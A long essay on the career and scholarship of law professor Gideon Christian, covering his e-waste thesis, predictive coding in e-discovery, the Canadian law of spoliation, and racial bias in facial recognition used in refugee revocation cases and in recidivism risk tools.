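# Gideon Christian: legal career and scholarship on artificial intelligence and law

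## Education in Lagos and Ottawa, and a doctorate on electronic waste

Gideon Christian is a Nigerian-trained Canadian lawyer and an associate professor at the University of Calgary's Faculty of Law, where he holds a research chair in AI and law. He is best known for his work on racial bias in facial recognition and other AI systems that Canadian public bodies use. He calls this problem algorithmic racism, meaning race-based bias that arises when people use AI tools to make decisions and that produces unfair outcomes for people of a particular race. Before taking up the subject, he wrote a doctorate on discarded electronics and worked as a litigator for the federal Department of Justice.

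He earned his first law degree, an LLB, at the University of Lagos in 2002, according to the University of Calgary's *Dr. Gideon Christian* profile, and joined the bar. He wanted to be a professor. In *Life as an international student in Canada meant crushing poverty*, a first-person essay for the broadcaster CBC, Christian (2023) wrote that he had no political connections and believed he needed the prestige of a foreign degree to make up for it. He applied for a master's at the University of Ottawa and told the university that he could not study without funding. The university admitted him in 2006 but had not yet decided whether to fund him. He moved to Ottawa and started classes, and two weeks later he learned that he would get no funding. When his savings ran out, he turned to the student food bank, where he also volunteered. By the fourth month he could no longer pay for his basement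 room. A schoolmate from Nigeria, whom he ran into after 16 years, gave him a room for the next four months.

He finished the LLM, with a specialisation in law and technology, in 2008. That year he published an article in an African library-science journal on open access and the developing world, and in 2009 he published one in the *Canadian Journal of Law & Technology* on data security breaches. He completed his PhD, also at Ottawa, in 2014. His thesis was on the trade in used computers, televisions and refrigerators from rich countries to poor ones, and the junk shipped with them.

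### The fieldwork

This time Christian had funding. In the acknowledgements to his thesis, *Sustainable Legal Framework for Transboundary Movement of Electronic Waste* (2014), he thanked the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council for a Joseph-Armand Bombardier award and the University of Ottawa for a scholarship that covered tuition. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, paid for his fieldwork in Nigeria. He had worked at the IDRC and thanked his "former colleagues" there. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, paid for his fieldwork in Ghana. Amir Attaran, whom he called his mentor, and Markus Gehring co-supervised the thesis.

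Christian spent twelve weeks in Lagos and Ibadan in early 2011, working with the Basel Convention's regional centre, and twelve weeks in Accra in mid-2012 with a local environmental group, Green Advocacy. In Lagos, bad press about dumping had made traders wary of strangers asking questions. He watched the markets instead, and interviewed in detail one importer, two retailers, a repair technician and a scavenger. He also talked to officials and café owners. People in Accra talked more freely, but he still interviewed only seven people in the trade there. His figures for profit margins (28 to 35 percent for importers, 15 to 25 percent for retailers) are therefore best read as what a few traders told him.

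The study's design is also lopsided. Christian went to Nigeria mainly to study the economic benefits and to Ghana mainly to study the damage to health and the environment, so the thesis weighs benefits documented mostly in one country against harms documented mostly in another.

### One container

Christian estimated from studies in both countries and his own interviews that about 70 percent of imported used electronics work and about 30 percent are junk. At those rates, a shipping container of 400 used desktop computers sent from North America to Lagos would hold 280 that work and 120 that don't.

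The shipments include broken machines because many firms that call themselves recyclers load old equipment without sorting it. They often collect the equipment for a fee, and they export it because proper recycling is expensive and a buyer abroad will pay for the whole load. Freight costs $4,000 to $5,000, and the voyage takes about 40 days. The importer writes "used goods" on the customs form because the word "electronics" draws closer inspection. Customs officers inspect the load by eye. At the time of the fieldwork, no Nigerian law restricted such imports or required testing.

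At the market, the importer opens the container in front of waiting retailers, who can choose what they want but can't plug anything in. The exporter's side has often cut off the power cables before loading to prevent testing. If buyers could test the goods, they would take the 280 that work and leave the importer with the 120 that don't. Retailers therefore find out what works only when they get back to their shops. A technician repairs some of the failures, charging as little as $2 for labour on a crashed hard drive. Retailers sell what can't be fixed to scavengers, for up to 95 percent less than they paid.

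The 280 working machines matter because local businesses relied on used equipment. Christian saw no new computers in the ten internet cafés he visited in Lagos, where an hour online cost about $0.75, roughly a third of the price five years earlier. At the University of Ibadan he counted about 150 small operators, many of them women, who typed and photocopied for students without computers. Nearly all of these operators used imported second-hand equipment. A used 15-inch television cost about $38, compared with $125 for a new one.

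The rest of the load ends up at sites like Agbogbloshie, the dumpsite in Accra where Christian did part of his fieldwork. Dismantlers there broke open monitors with hammers to get at the copper. Teenagers, most of them under 16, worked without masks, burning the insulation off cables for about $4 a day. He cites a 2010 study by Green Advocacy and the Blacksmith Institute, which tested only for lead and found up to 18,125 parts per million in the soil. The US standard for children's play areas is 400. Another study compared blood samples from 87 people exposed to the site with samples from 87 neighbours who were not. Lead levels averaged 0.44 parts per million in the exposed group and 0.19 in the other. Christian observed that the scavengers and dismantlers earned the least of anyone in the chain and ran the greatest risk to their health.

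The 30 percent figure needs a caveat. If "functional" means working on arrival, some of the 120 non-working computers are repairable, and his own account of the technicians shows that some go back on sale. The share that reaches the dump must then be smaller than the share that arrives not working.

### Why the law lets it through

The Basel Convention of 1989, which controls shipments of hazardous waste between countries, governs this trade. An exporting state must notify the importing state and get its written consent before a shipment leaves. Broken computers, which contain lead, mercury and cadmium, generally fall under these rules. But an annex exempts electronic equipment "destined for direct reuse", and Christian attributes the whole problem to this exemption. The exemption is sensible for a computer that someone goes on using, since it is not waste, but nobody has to show that the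 equipment can be reused. An exporter can therefore take all 400 computers outside the treaty by declaring that they are for reuse.

In 1995 the parties adopted an amendment, known as the Basel Ban, to stop all hazardous waste exports from rich countries to poorer ones. When Christian wrote, states still disagreed about whether enough of them had ratified it for it to take effect. Canada had ratified the Convention but not the ban, and the United States had ratified neither. Even in full force, the ban would not close the gap, because, like the Convention, it applies only to what counts as waste.

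The Basel Ban entered into force in December 2019. Since January 2025, further amendments proposed by Ghana and Switzerland have put all electronic waste, hazardous or not, under the consent procedure. This rule is stricter on the 120 dead computers than the one Christian criticised, but it does not include the compulsory label he wanted to show that the other 280 work.

### A label, then a ban

Under Christian's proposal, someone in the exporting country would test each used machine and put a coded label on those that work, and the importing country would refuse any used machine without a label. *Trade Measures for Regulating Transboundary Movement of Electronic Waste*, his 2017 article based on the thesis, proposes building on e-Stewards, an existing scheme that certifies recyclers and forbids them to export untested or broken equipment to developing countries. A customs officer in Lagos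 would only need to check for the label. From the container in the example, 280 computers would be imported and 120 would stay in the exporting country.

Certification would have drawbacks. During his fieldwork, Christian found that a few importers already insisted on tested stock. They paid more for it and made a thinner margin, though they sold it faster. Certification would push the whole market in that direction and raise prices, when café owners and students value the trade mostly because it is cheap. It would also keep out broken machines that Lagos technicians could have fixed. The thesis cites an estimate that refurbishing employed about 21,600 people in the city. Christian does not address either drawback in the 2017 article, and the second seems to me too easily overlooked, given how warmly he wrote about the repairers' skill.

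The label and the ban are different measures under trade law, and Christian defends them separately. A compulsory label counts as a "technical regulation" under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. A country that adopts one may not treat imports from one member worse than "like products" from another. Christian's scheme would require labels on used computers but not new ones. If the two are like products, an exporter of used computers has grounds for complaint.

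WTO tribunals judge whether products are alike by their physical properties, their end uses, consumers' tastes and their tariff classification. On physical properties, Christian relies on an asbestos dispute in which the WTO's Appellate Body allowed health risks to count. He applies this reasoning to used computers shipped to poor countries, which are much more likely to end up in a dump. On end uses, he cites a clove cigarette dispute in which the same body held that two products are not alike merely because people smoke both. On tastes, he argues that low incomes lead people to buy used goods.

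The argument about tastes is hard to reconcile with his own fieldwork. A retailer in Lagos told him that some customers who could afford new equipment chose used equipment because it lasted longer, which suggests that the two compete for the same buyers. He also lists tariff classification as a criterion but never applies it. Applying it would probably have weakened his case because, as Stanford Law School has noted, recyclable electronics travelled under the same customs codes as finished ones, which made countries hesitate to ban them. His fallback argument looks stronger. Even between like products, WTO law allows a disadvantage that stems only from a legitimate regulatory distinction, and protecting health can justify such a distinction.

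Christian concedes that his proposed ban on unlabelled equipment would breach Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which forbids members to prohibit imports from one another. He relies on the exception in Article XX(b) for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". To use it, a government must show that its policy addresses a real health risk, that no less restrictive measure is reasonably available, and that it is not applying the ban as a cover for protectionism or arbitrary discrimination.

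His main precedent is Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres. Brazil argued that waste tyres gave off toxic smoke when burned and bred mosquitoes when discarded. The European Communities replied that Brazil could bury, stockpile, incinerate or recycle them. The Appellate Body found those alternatives too costly or technically difficult for Brazil and accepted the ban as necessary. Christian makes the same case for electronics, arguing that landfills leak, open burning releases toxins, and developing countries mostly lack the plants that would make recycling safer. *Can a WTO Member Restrict or Regulate the Importation of E-Waste?*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, reaches much the same conclusion from the same case.

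Brazil had applied its ban unevenly to comply with an arbitral ruling, and the Appellate Body held that this reason had nothing to do with the ban's purpose. A Nigerian ban would therefore have to stop computers that no longer work from every country alike. Christian thinks a ban that ignores origin would be difficult to fault as discriminatory, and the case supports him on that point.

### What he asks of producers

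Because border checks do not change what is inside the machines, Christian's thesis also asks rich countries to make manufacturers use fewer toxic substances, design equipment that is easier to reuse and recycle, and take it back at the end of its life. He bases this division of labour on "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle of international environmental law under which all states share a duty but do not all owe the same thing. There is also a practical reason for it, since the big manufacturers are based in rich countries, whose regulators can regulate them directly. Better design would help only with computers not yet built, so it would not help with the 120 in the container.

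By 2017 his emphasis had moved to the importing countries. Christian wrote in the article that governments of rich countries had little incentive to stop a trade that rid them cheaply of their waste, so serious measures had to come from the countries that bore the burden. Both his thesis and his later research on AI concern systems that burden people who have little say in how others design or use them. In the thesis, these people are the retailers who are not allowed to plug in a computer before paying for it and the teenagers who burn its cables. This resemblance is not evidence that he planned one project as preparation for the other.

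## Government litigation, electronic evidence and teaching at Calgary

For about five years before he became a professor in 2019, Christian worked full time for the federal Department of Justice, which represents the Canadian government in court. He was legal counsel on the Evidence Management Team in the department's National Litigation Sector. He also taught part time as an adjunct professor at the University of Ottawa's law faculty. Ogunbufunmi, in *Weaving AI into the Law*, a 2020 interview for the website Africa Legal, describes him as a technology lawyer who used AI and computer analytics for e-discovery in high-profile cases. E-discovery is the search, review and exchange of electronic documents that the parties to a lawsuit must disclose.

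The work is laborious because each side must hand over every relevant document, including those that damage its own case, but may withhold privileged ones, such as a lawyer's advice to a client. Reviewers therefore check the whole collection for relevance, then check the relevant documents for privilege. Disclosing a privileged document by mistake is hard to undo because an opponent who has read it can't forget what it says.

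Most lawyers narrow down documents with keyword searches, which work badly on large collections. In *Predictive Coding* (2019), an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, Christian gives the example of a lawyer looking for documents about cars. A search for "auto*" also brings up "autonomy", and a search for "car" misses "vehicle".

### How predictive coding works

Predictive coding uses machine learning to sort documents as relevant or not, after training on a sample labelled by lawyers. For example, a company might have 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant to a lawsuit, but nobody yet knows which.

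The lawyers first pick a sample, called a seed set. Someone who knows the case well, usually a senior lawyer, labels each document in it as relevant or not. The software builds a formula from the concepts that separate the two groups. It then labels another batch, the lawyers correct its mistakes, and the software trains on the corrections. They repeat this until the results stabilise. *I, Robot-Reviewer?*, a guide to AI in e-discovery by the law firm Torys, explains that the software then scores the whole collection and reviewers start with the highest-scoring documents.

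If the tool selects 12,000 documents and 8,000 of them are relevant, its recall is the share of all relevant documents that it found, here 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80 percent. Its precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant, 8,000 out of 12,000, or about 67 percent. The other side in the lawsuit cares mostly about recall, because the tool missed 2,000 documents that side was entitled to see. The company paying the reviewers cares more about precision, because they will read 4,000 irrelevant documents. Accuracy, the share of all documents labelled correctly, would be a useless measure here because this tool scores 99.4 percent and a tool that selected nothing would score 99 percent.

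In a real case the lawyers don't know how many documents are relevant, so they have to estimate recall by sampling what the tool left out. If they read a random 1,500 of the 988,000 documents left out here, they should expect to find about three relevant ones. By chance they could find one or six instead, which would change the estimate of recall to 92 percent or 67 percent. A precise estimate requires a much bigger sample. Christian's article describes training the software until it reaches an "acceptable rate of accuracy", but it doesn't propose a figure for recall or precision, which is a significant gap because the article urges courts to accept the method.

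### The argument for using it in Canada

Christian's main claim is that Canadian courts can approve predictive coding under their existing rules. Opponents in several countries had argued that discovery rules don't provide for it. His best answer comes from a 2015 Irish case, *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v Quinn*, in which the plaintiffs had 670,809 documents to review after removing duplicates. They estimated that ten experienced reviewers would need nine months and €2 million to read them. The judge observed that the Irish rules did not prescribe manual review either. They required a reasonable search, which can miss some documents.

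That also answers the objection that the software misses relevant documents, provided that people miss at least as many. The judges who approved the method relied on two studies from around 2010, which both found that it did better than manual review. The evidence on cost is weaker. Christian acknowledges that critics had found little empirical support for the promised savings, and that an English court accepted them anyway in a case where both sides had consented. In a second English case, one side put the cost at £132,000, against at least £250,000 for keyword searching, and the other side offered no contrary evidence. Near the end of the article he treats the savings as established, which is more than estimates from parties who wanted to use the software can support.

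Christian found few Canadian decisions on document-review software. The clearest was a 2018 ruling of the Competition Tribunal in a case against the ticket seller Live Nation. The company's lawyers had labelled 8,287 sample documents, and the software had cut a collection of 2.5 million to 55,000. The Competition Commissioner complained that the search had turned up too little but did not object to the technology. The Tribunal therefore heard no argument against the software when it said it encouraged "modern tools" where they work as well as the usual method. Christian suspects that Canadian case law is sparse partly because lawyers use the software without first asking the court or their opponents.

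The most original part of the article is about whether a party must show its opponent the seed set. Courts that approve predictive coding usually want the party using it to be open about its method. One American judge refused to let an insurer use predictive coding, largely because it had dropped an agreed manual review of some 565,000 documents and switched on its own. Another judge allowed a similar switch after the party promised to share its seed set. But Canadian and American law protects material that lawyers prepare mainly for a lawsuit, known in Canada as litigation privilege, so that they can work out their strategy in private.

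Christian argues that whether privilege covers a seed set depends on how the lawyers chose the documents in it. If a computer drew them at random, the selection reveals nothing about the lawyers' thinking and they have no claim to privilege. If the lawyers picked the documents by hand, the selection shows what they think matters, and privilege should cover it. For a mixture, he would go by whichever method dominated. He relies on *Sporck v Peil*, a 1985 American appeal in which a lawyer had chosen a few documents from hundreds of thousands to prepare a witness. The court held that the opponent, which already had the documents, could not find out which ones the lawyer had picked. No court had yet ruled that the same protection covers a seed set.

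The trouble with this position is that hand-picked samples are also the most likely to go wrong. A lawyer who overlooks a category of documents, or would prefer not to find it, trains the software to overlook it too, and Christian himself invokes "garbage in, garbage out". His rule would hide the samples that an opponent has most reason to inspect. He concedes that insisting on privilege could slow the technology's acceptance, and suggests that the two sides build the seed set together or use software that learns continuously from reviewers' decisions and needs no seed set. The plaintiffs in the Irish case offered an expert's certificate that the review was statistically valid. That looks more practical when the parties don't trust each other, because checking the results can reveal poor recall without revealing anyone's strategy.

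Christian concludes the article by arguing that a litigator's professional duty of competence should include knowing the relevant technology. He cites a 2018 Ontario case in which a judge capped the legal costs that the winning side could recover because its lawyer should have used AI to prepare more cheaply.

### From practice to the university

Christian joined the University of Calgary as an assistant professor in August 2019. The article, published that year, lists him as on leave from the Justice Department. In March 2026 he told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology that he had thought AI was objective until he read "Machine Bias", an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica into racial bias in a tool for predicting reoffending (*Evidence*, 2026). He said this had led him from legal practice to academia.

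"Machine Bias" probably explains Christian's choice of subject better than his choice of profession. In the 2020 interview he named a love of research and of passing on knowledge as a major factor in his academic career, and he had published two law books before he graduated from Lagos. The change of subject also took time to reach his published work, since the predictive coding article discusses errors, cost and secrecy at length but does not raise racial bias.

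### When the evidence is gone

His next long article on evidence, *A “Century” Overdue* (*Alberta Law Review*, 2022), was about the destruction of documents. He had first written about this in a September 2020 blog post, *Revisiting the Doctrine of Spoliation in the Age of Electronic Documents*, when the pandemic had moved office conversations onto email and Zoom.

Spoliation is the destruction of evidence relevant to litigation, and the Canadian law on it came from an 1896 Supreme Court decision, *St. Louis v The Queen*. A contractor had sued the Crown for money owed on construction work. His employees had already thrown out the time sheets and pay records, as they routinely did. The trial court assumed that they were covering up a fraud and dismissed the claim. The Supreme Court reversed the decision because the employees had thrown out the records before anyone expected a lawsuit. Later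 courts took from the case the rule that when a party destroys evidence on purpose to affect litigation, the court presumes that the evidence would have hurt that party. The party may then try to prove otherwise.

Intent is the hardest part of the rule to apply to electronic documents. A judge can infer a motive from the effort of burning forty boxes of paper, but a company's email system may delete old messages on a schedule set years earlier. Even deliberate deletion can be ambiguous. In one Ontario case, a beneficiary wiped a dead man's hard drive shortly after his death, and the court found that the purpose was not to destroy evidence. Electronic files also carry metadata, such as who edited a document and when, which is lost if someone keeps only a printed copy. However, a deleted file often survives on the disk or in a backup, so a court may have to consider whether anything has been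 lost.

Christian mainly criticizes the remedy. The 1896 rule offers only the presumption, which may be too harsh when the missing document hardly mattered and too mild when the destruction was flagrant. In a 2005 case, an Ontario court struck out a defendant's entire defence because he had run anti-forensic software on a laptop while under a court order to preserve its contents. Judges can do this under their general powers, but Christian worries that they will treat similar cases differently and that companies can't judge the risk of their deletion policies.

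He wants Canadian rules of court to set out the remedies, starting from the 2015 version of Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. That rule applies when a party loses electronic information it should have kept because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nobody can restore or replace the information. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order only what is needed to cure the harm. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the information, the judge may presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury to do so, or end the case. The rule would help with careless losses, which the Canadian doctrine does not cover. It would bring less certainty than Christian hopes, because judges would still have to decide what a party intended and could choose among the sanctions or impose none.

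Two Canadian courts have cited the article. The University of Calgary's *Professor's paper cited in two decisions* (2025) announced both citations but did not describe what either judge took from it. The Ontario Court of Appeal cited it in *SS&C Technologies v. Bank of New York Mellon* (2024). SS&C sold market prices to the bank, which passed them on to affiliates that had no right to them. When SS&C found out and asked the bank to preserve its usage records, the bank declined, and by trial it could not account for 55.4 percent of the data. The trial judge declined to find that the bank had committed a tort of spoliation, but he inferred that unauthorised affiliates had used the missing share and awarded about US$5.7 million for it. The Court of Appeal left that sum in place.

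The Alberta case, Justice Mandziuk's *La Trace v Warkentin Building Movers* (2025), was about a house that hit a tree while a moving company was transporting it. According to Canadian Lawyer's summary, a central question was whether the owners could have repaired the damaged structures instead of replacing them. These facts have little to do with email servers, so the article has been of some use to judges outside the problem that prompted it.

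The Ontario dispute led to the Supreme Court's first spoliation decision in over a century, according to Miller Thomson's *Spoliation after SS&C Technologies*. In July 2026 the judges held unanimously that the bank had committed spoliation, and they sent the damages back to the trial court because the inferences drawn against the bank had been too mild. Canadian Lawyer's *SCC rules Bank of New York Mellon's destruction of evidence* quotes them as writing that spoliation now occurs "instantaneously at the click of a button". Christian had made much the same point four years earlier. The judges also confirmed that courts may choose among remedies, as he had wanted.

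The court did this by restating the common law, whereas Christian had asked for new rules of court. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of *SS&C Technologies Canada Corp. v. Bank of New York Mellon Corp* (2026), once a party proves spoliation, judges must presume that the missing evidence was unfavourable to whoever destroyed it. The American rule only permits this presumption, and Christian had warned that the presumption could be excessive for a document of marginal importance.

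### The wrong username

Christian returned to electronic evidence in 2026 with *How an Underscore Sent an Innocent Man to Jail*, a comment on the prosecution of Brandon Klayme of Nova Scotia. A mother in Wisconsin had found sexual messages from a man calling himself "Jay" on her 12-year-old daughter's phone. Police extracted 125 messages from a Kik messaging account whose username had two underscores between "fus" and "ro", but the information they received from Kik was for a different account, with one underscore. The name comes from a shout in the video game Skyrim, so two people could easily have chosen similar usernames.

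HotHardware's *Skyrim Username Mix-Up Sent Innocent Man To Prison For 18 Months* blames the sheriff's office for misreading the name, while TechSpot reports that it is unclear whether the police or Kik made the error. Kik supplied an email address, Google linked it to an internet connection in Canada, and Halifax police traced the connection through the provider. Each step relied on the result of the one before, so each could be accurate and still lead to the wrong man. Klayme received an 18-month sentence after a trial in 2023. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in July 2026 and declared him "factually innocent", according to *The underscore that destroyed a life, and what it says about us* (2026), a blog post citing the *New York Times*. The predictive coding article deals with large collections in which a few thousand errors may be tolerable, whereas an error of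 one character led to Klayme's conviction.

### Teaching

At Calgary, Christian has taught civil procedure, legal ethics, civil and criminal trial advocacy, and a course on legal data and analytics. He told Ogunbufunmi that preparing classes in his first year had come at the expense of his research, though he finished the predictive coding article. When teaching moved online in 2020, he sent his students a short video before term to reassure them.

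He also used the disruption to design a course called eLitigation, which he planned to teach from 2021. It trains students to start and run a lawsuit using technology, with as little in-person contact as possible. According to the interview, it is the first of its kind at a Canadian law faculty. The course follows from his argument about competence, since lawyers who have a duty to understand these tools need to be taught to use them. He was nominated for a students' union teaching award in 2021 and received the law faculty's Howard Tidswell Memorial Award for Teaching Excellence in 2022.

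In 2023 the Ontario Bar Association Foundation awarded Christian its $15,000 Chief Justice of Ontario Fellowship in Research. Lexum, a legal technology company of which he is a director, says the fellowship is for developing ethical guidelines for lawyers' use of generative AI. His University of Calgary profile lists the guidelines as a current research project and doesn't include a finished version among his publications.

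## Research on racial bias in AI, and who paid for it

Christian set out his idea of algorithmic racism in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Racism and the Canadian Criminal Justice System*, a column published on the legal website Slaw in October 2020, a little over a year after he joined the University of Calgary. He defined it as "systemic, race-based bias" that leads to unfair outcomes, and traced it to training data. One example was "carding", in which police stop people and record their details. Critics had long said that officers in Toronto, Edmonton and Halifax aimed it at young Black and Indigenous people. Christian thought this bias was harder to see than open racism because it is buried in data and people assume software is colour-blind.

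The definition is about outcomes, so it can apply even if nobody intended harm. But it doesn't specify what makes an outcome unfair, and that question comes up in both of his main studies.

### How a photo match becomes evidence

The first study, *The New Jim Crow* (2024), is a *McGill Law Journal* article about facial recognition in refugee status revocation, the proceeding in which Canada seeks to cancel protection it has granted. The software turns a face image into a numerical template and compares it with other templates. It can compare a traveller with a single passport photo, as at an airport kiosk, or search a whole database for one face.

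In a typical case, a Somali refugee has no identity papers, which is common because Somalia has lacked a functioning government since 1991. She wins protection on her own testimony and that of people who know her. Officials later find a photo of a Kenyan who entered Canada on a study permit at about the same time. The government submits both photos to the Refugee Protection Division, the tribunal that decides refugee claims, and asks it to cancel her status, arguing that she lied about who she was. A tribunal member uses the photos, along with travel and school records, to decide whether the two are the same woman.

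How officials found the second photo matters because a database search is designed to find faces that look alike. Suppose a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000. A search of a million photos would then produce about ten false matches, even if the refugee isn't in the database. If the error rate for her group were ten times higher, it would produce about a hundred. An official who then compares the photos by eye is looking at faces already selected for their resemblance, so a strong resemblance proves less than it seems to.

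In an older Alberta case that Biometric Update covered, software scored two photos as an 82.5 percent match, and the supervisor of the province's facial recognition unit then compared them by hand. The adjudicator at the 2015 hearing knew about both steps. In most of the cases Christian studied, the government denied using such software or refused to explain its method.

### What the Federal Court decided

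Christian learned of the issue from the Federal Court's 2022 decision in *Barre v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*. Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh had won refugee status as Somalis, but the government later alleged that they were two Kenyan students. Barre and Hosh suspected that the Canada Border Services Agency had used Clearview AI, a company whose software searches photos of faces copied from the internet. They asked the tribunal to make the government disclose how it had identified them. The government refused, citing section 22(2) of the *Privacy Act*, and the tribunal agreed.

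Justice Avvy Go noted that the section covers information the federal police gather while policing for a province or municipality, and that there was no sign of that here. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that the tribunal should not have relied on the section. Go also found that the tribunal had not properly explained why it thought the photos showed the same people, given that one woman's ears and hair were covered in one photo. She sent the case back to a new panel.

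The judge did not decide how officials had found the photos. She wrote that if they had used software, the match might be less reliable, since studies showed more errors for women of colour. If an analyst had made the comparison, she wrote, the tribunal should still have asked about it. Christian, however, wrote in the McGill article and in *AI Facial Recognition Technology in the Canadian Immigration System*, a 2023 piece for the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association, that the court accepted that officials had used facial recognition. He also wrote that it accepted or acknowledged a description of the technology as an unreliable pseudoscience, but that description comes from the judge's summary of the women's argument.

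The misreading matters because the border agency has denied using facial recognition. It did so in Keung's *Did Canada use facial-recognition software to strip two refugees of their status?* (2022), a *Toronto Star* report, and again in 2023 to Christian, who replied that the denial seemed contrary to the facts in *Barre*. By the time the McGill article came out, the agency had deployed ReportIn, which uses facial recognition to track people facing deportation. That undercuts any general denial, but it doesn't show how officials found the photos in the earlier cases.

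Nadia Saed Abdulle lost her Federal Court challenge in *Abdulle v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), which arose from the government's appeal against the original grant of her refugee status. On that appeal, she admitted that she and her supporting witness had given false testimony at the first hearing. The appeal tribunal also relied on matching marks on the brow, nose and lip and a scar on the chin. Her argument about facial recognition failed because she had not asked the tribunal to order disclosure. Christian describes this technicality as the reason her court challenge failed, and calls the case another revocation, though the government was appealing the original grant. Justice Richard Mosley called the weaknesses of facial recognition "common knowledge", but he had no evidence that officials had used it. The government said only that it had used "traditional investigation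 techniques".

Of the three cases, *AB v Canada* (2023) is the clearest about the technology. A refugee from Cameroon applied for an Ontario driver's licence, and the province's transport ministry ran her photo through facial recognition software, which matched it to another woman. The ministry passed the match to the federal immigration department, which applied to the tribunal to revoke her refugee status. The tribunal refused her request to make a ministry official testify about the match, and revoked her status. Christian filed a freedom of information request for the agreement that allowed the ministry to share her data. He received only a general agreement from 1983, which he doubts covers the transfer.

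His argument from procedural fairness, the duty to let people know the case against them and answer it, does not depend on proving that officials used software. The duty is stronger when a person has more to lose, and someone who loses refugee status may be deported to a country where she is in danger. She can't challenge a photo match without knowing how officials made it.

The best support for this is the Federal Court's decision in *Ali v Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2024), which the McGill article does not discuss. The government said it had matched Abdiqani Ibrahim Ali's photo by a "manual process", and the tribunal held that the method was irrelevant. Justice Michael Battista ruled that refugees in these proceedings are entitled to know where the evidence came from and what method produced it. Ali's side had asked for disclosure from the start, as Christian later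 advised refugee lawyers to do in his 2023 piece. According to Hiiraan Online's *Did Canada use facial recognition software to strip this Somali refugee* (2024), a repost of a *Toronto Star* report, Ali's lawyer was Tina Hlimi, who had argued Abdulle's case in the Federal Court.

The case law is not uniform. A few months earlier, in a different case also named *Ali*, another judge had ruled that an assurance that nobody had used facial recognition was enough, because the refugee had requested nothing more. Bias is also a risk without the software. In *Omar v. Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2023), the Federal Court called for alertness to "unconscious or implicit racial bias" in photo comparisons, though a later ruling allowed tribunals to keep using such comparisons.

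### The 34 percent figure

Christian told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology in 2026 that some studies put the error rate of facial recognition as high as 34 percent for Black women, against 0.8 percent for white men. The numbers come from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that tested whether three commercial programs correctly labelled faces in photos as male or female. The study did not test whether the programs could tell if two photos showed the same person, which was the question in *Barre*.

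The two figures also come from different products. IBM's program mislabelled 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, and a program from the Chinese company Face++ mislabelled 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the companies' programs a year later, the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17 percent at IBM, 4 percent at Face++ and 1.5 percent at Microsoft.

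A better source, which Christian also cites, is the 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of 189 face-matching programs from 99 developers. It measured false positives, in which a program wrongly matches two different people, the error that would hurt a refugee. When programs compared pairs of good-quality photos, false positives were more common for West African, East African and East Asian faces than for East European ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100. In searches of a database, Black women had the highest rate. A rate 100 times higher can still be low, such as one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, but in a search of a million photos it would produce a hundred false matches instead of one.

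The gap also varied between programs. Some programs developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and some of the most accurate search programs showed little difference between groups. So a refugee needs to know whether officials used a program and, if so, which one.

### The "new Jim Crow" comparison

The McGill article's title comes from Michelle Alexander's book on mass incarceration in the United States. Jim Crow laws enforced racial segregation there from the late nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth. Christian also points to a Canadian case, Viola Desmond's 1946 arrest for sitting in the whites-only section of a Nova Scotia theatre.

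Christian compares facial recognition to Jim Crow laws in three ways. The laws shut Black people out of places and benefits, with effects that outlasted the laws, and a wrong identification can permanently shut a refugee out of Canada. The laws also perpetuated discrimination, as does software that makes more mistakes with Black faces. Finally, the laws made segregation seem normal, and people who unlock their phones with their faces get used to the technology while governments adopt it without specific rules. He concludes that society needs a "technological civil rights movement".

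Christian concedes a difference in intent. Legislators wrote Jim Crow laws to segregate, whereas he attributes the software's bias to unrepresentative data and careless design. He answers that the result is the same, but the comparison then depends on evidence about results, and the court record contains little. In 2023 he counted five people who had challenged revocations of this kind, all of them Black and four of them women. Calculating a rate of wrongful revocation would also require knowing how many people officials investigated, how they chose them and how many matches were wrong. The court in *Barre* did not decide whether the two women were the Kenyan students.

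The first part of the comparison also mixes up two kinds of error. Christian warns that software will fail to recognise Black refugees and so deny them protection. In the revocation cases, the alleged error is that the government matched a refugee to a stranger. His argument would be stronger if he built it on false matches, where NIST found the large racial gaps.

His recommendations are milder than the title suggests. He proposes a moratorium on facial recognition in important immigration processes, such as refugee revocation, until the government has rules on fairness and transparency, and he declines to join activists who want to abolish the technology. The disclosure problem alone seems to justify a moratorium, even for readers who reject the analogy. He has also written a short comment on facial recognition in shops for ABlawg, the Calgary law faculty's blog. Private companies can also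 use the technology to exclude people, and the McGill article mentions that Madison Square Garden used it to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner.

### Predicting who will reoffend

Christian's second main study is about recidivism risk assessment, which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Courts and prisons use these assessments in bail, sentencing and corrections. The study led to *Framework for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a 2024 article in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Technology*. He had already argued for such a framework in the Slaw column and in a 2021 article from the University of Calgary. He wanted developers to train each tool on data that represents the people it will assess. He also wanted judges and officers to treat a score as one factor among many and be free to overrule it, and offenders to be able to find out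 how the tool produced their score.

Christian draws on two Supreme Court of Canada cases. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner objected to tools that psychologists had developed and tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. The court held that the prison service's legal duty to keep accurate information applied to the tools' results, though it rejected his constitutional claims. In *May v Ferndale* (2005), the court ruled that prisoners were entitled to see the scoring matrix behind their security classification. Christian applies the *May* ruling to commercial tools whose makers claim trade secrets. That is reasonable, but the prison service controlled the matrix in *May*, so the judges did not have to weigh a company's property rights.

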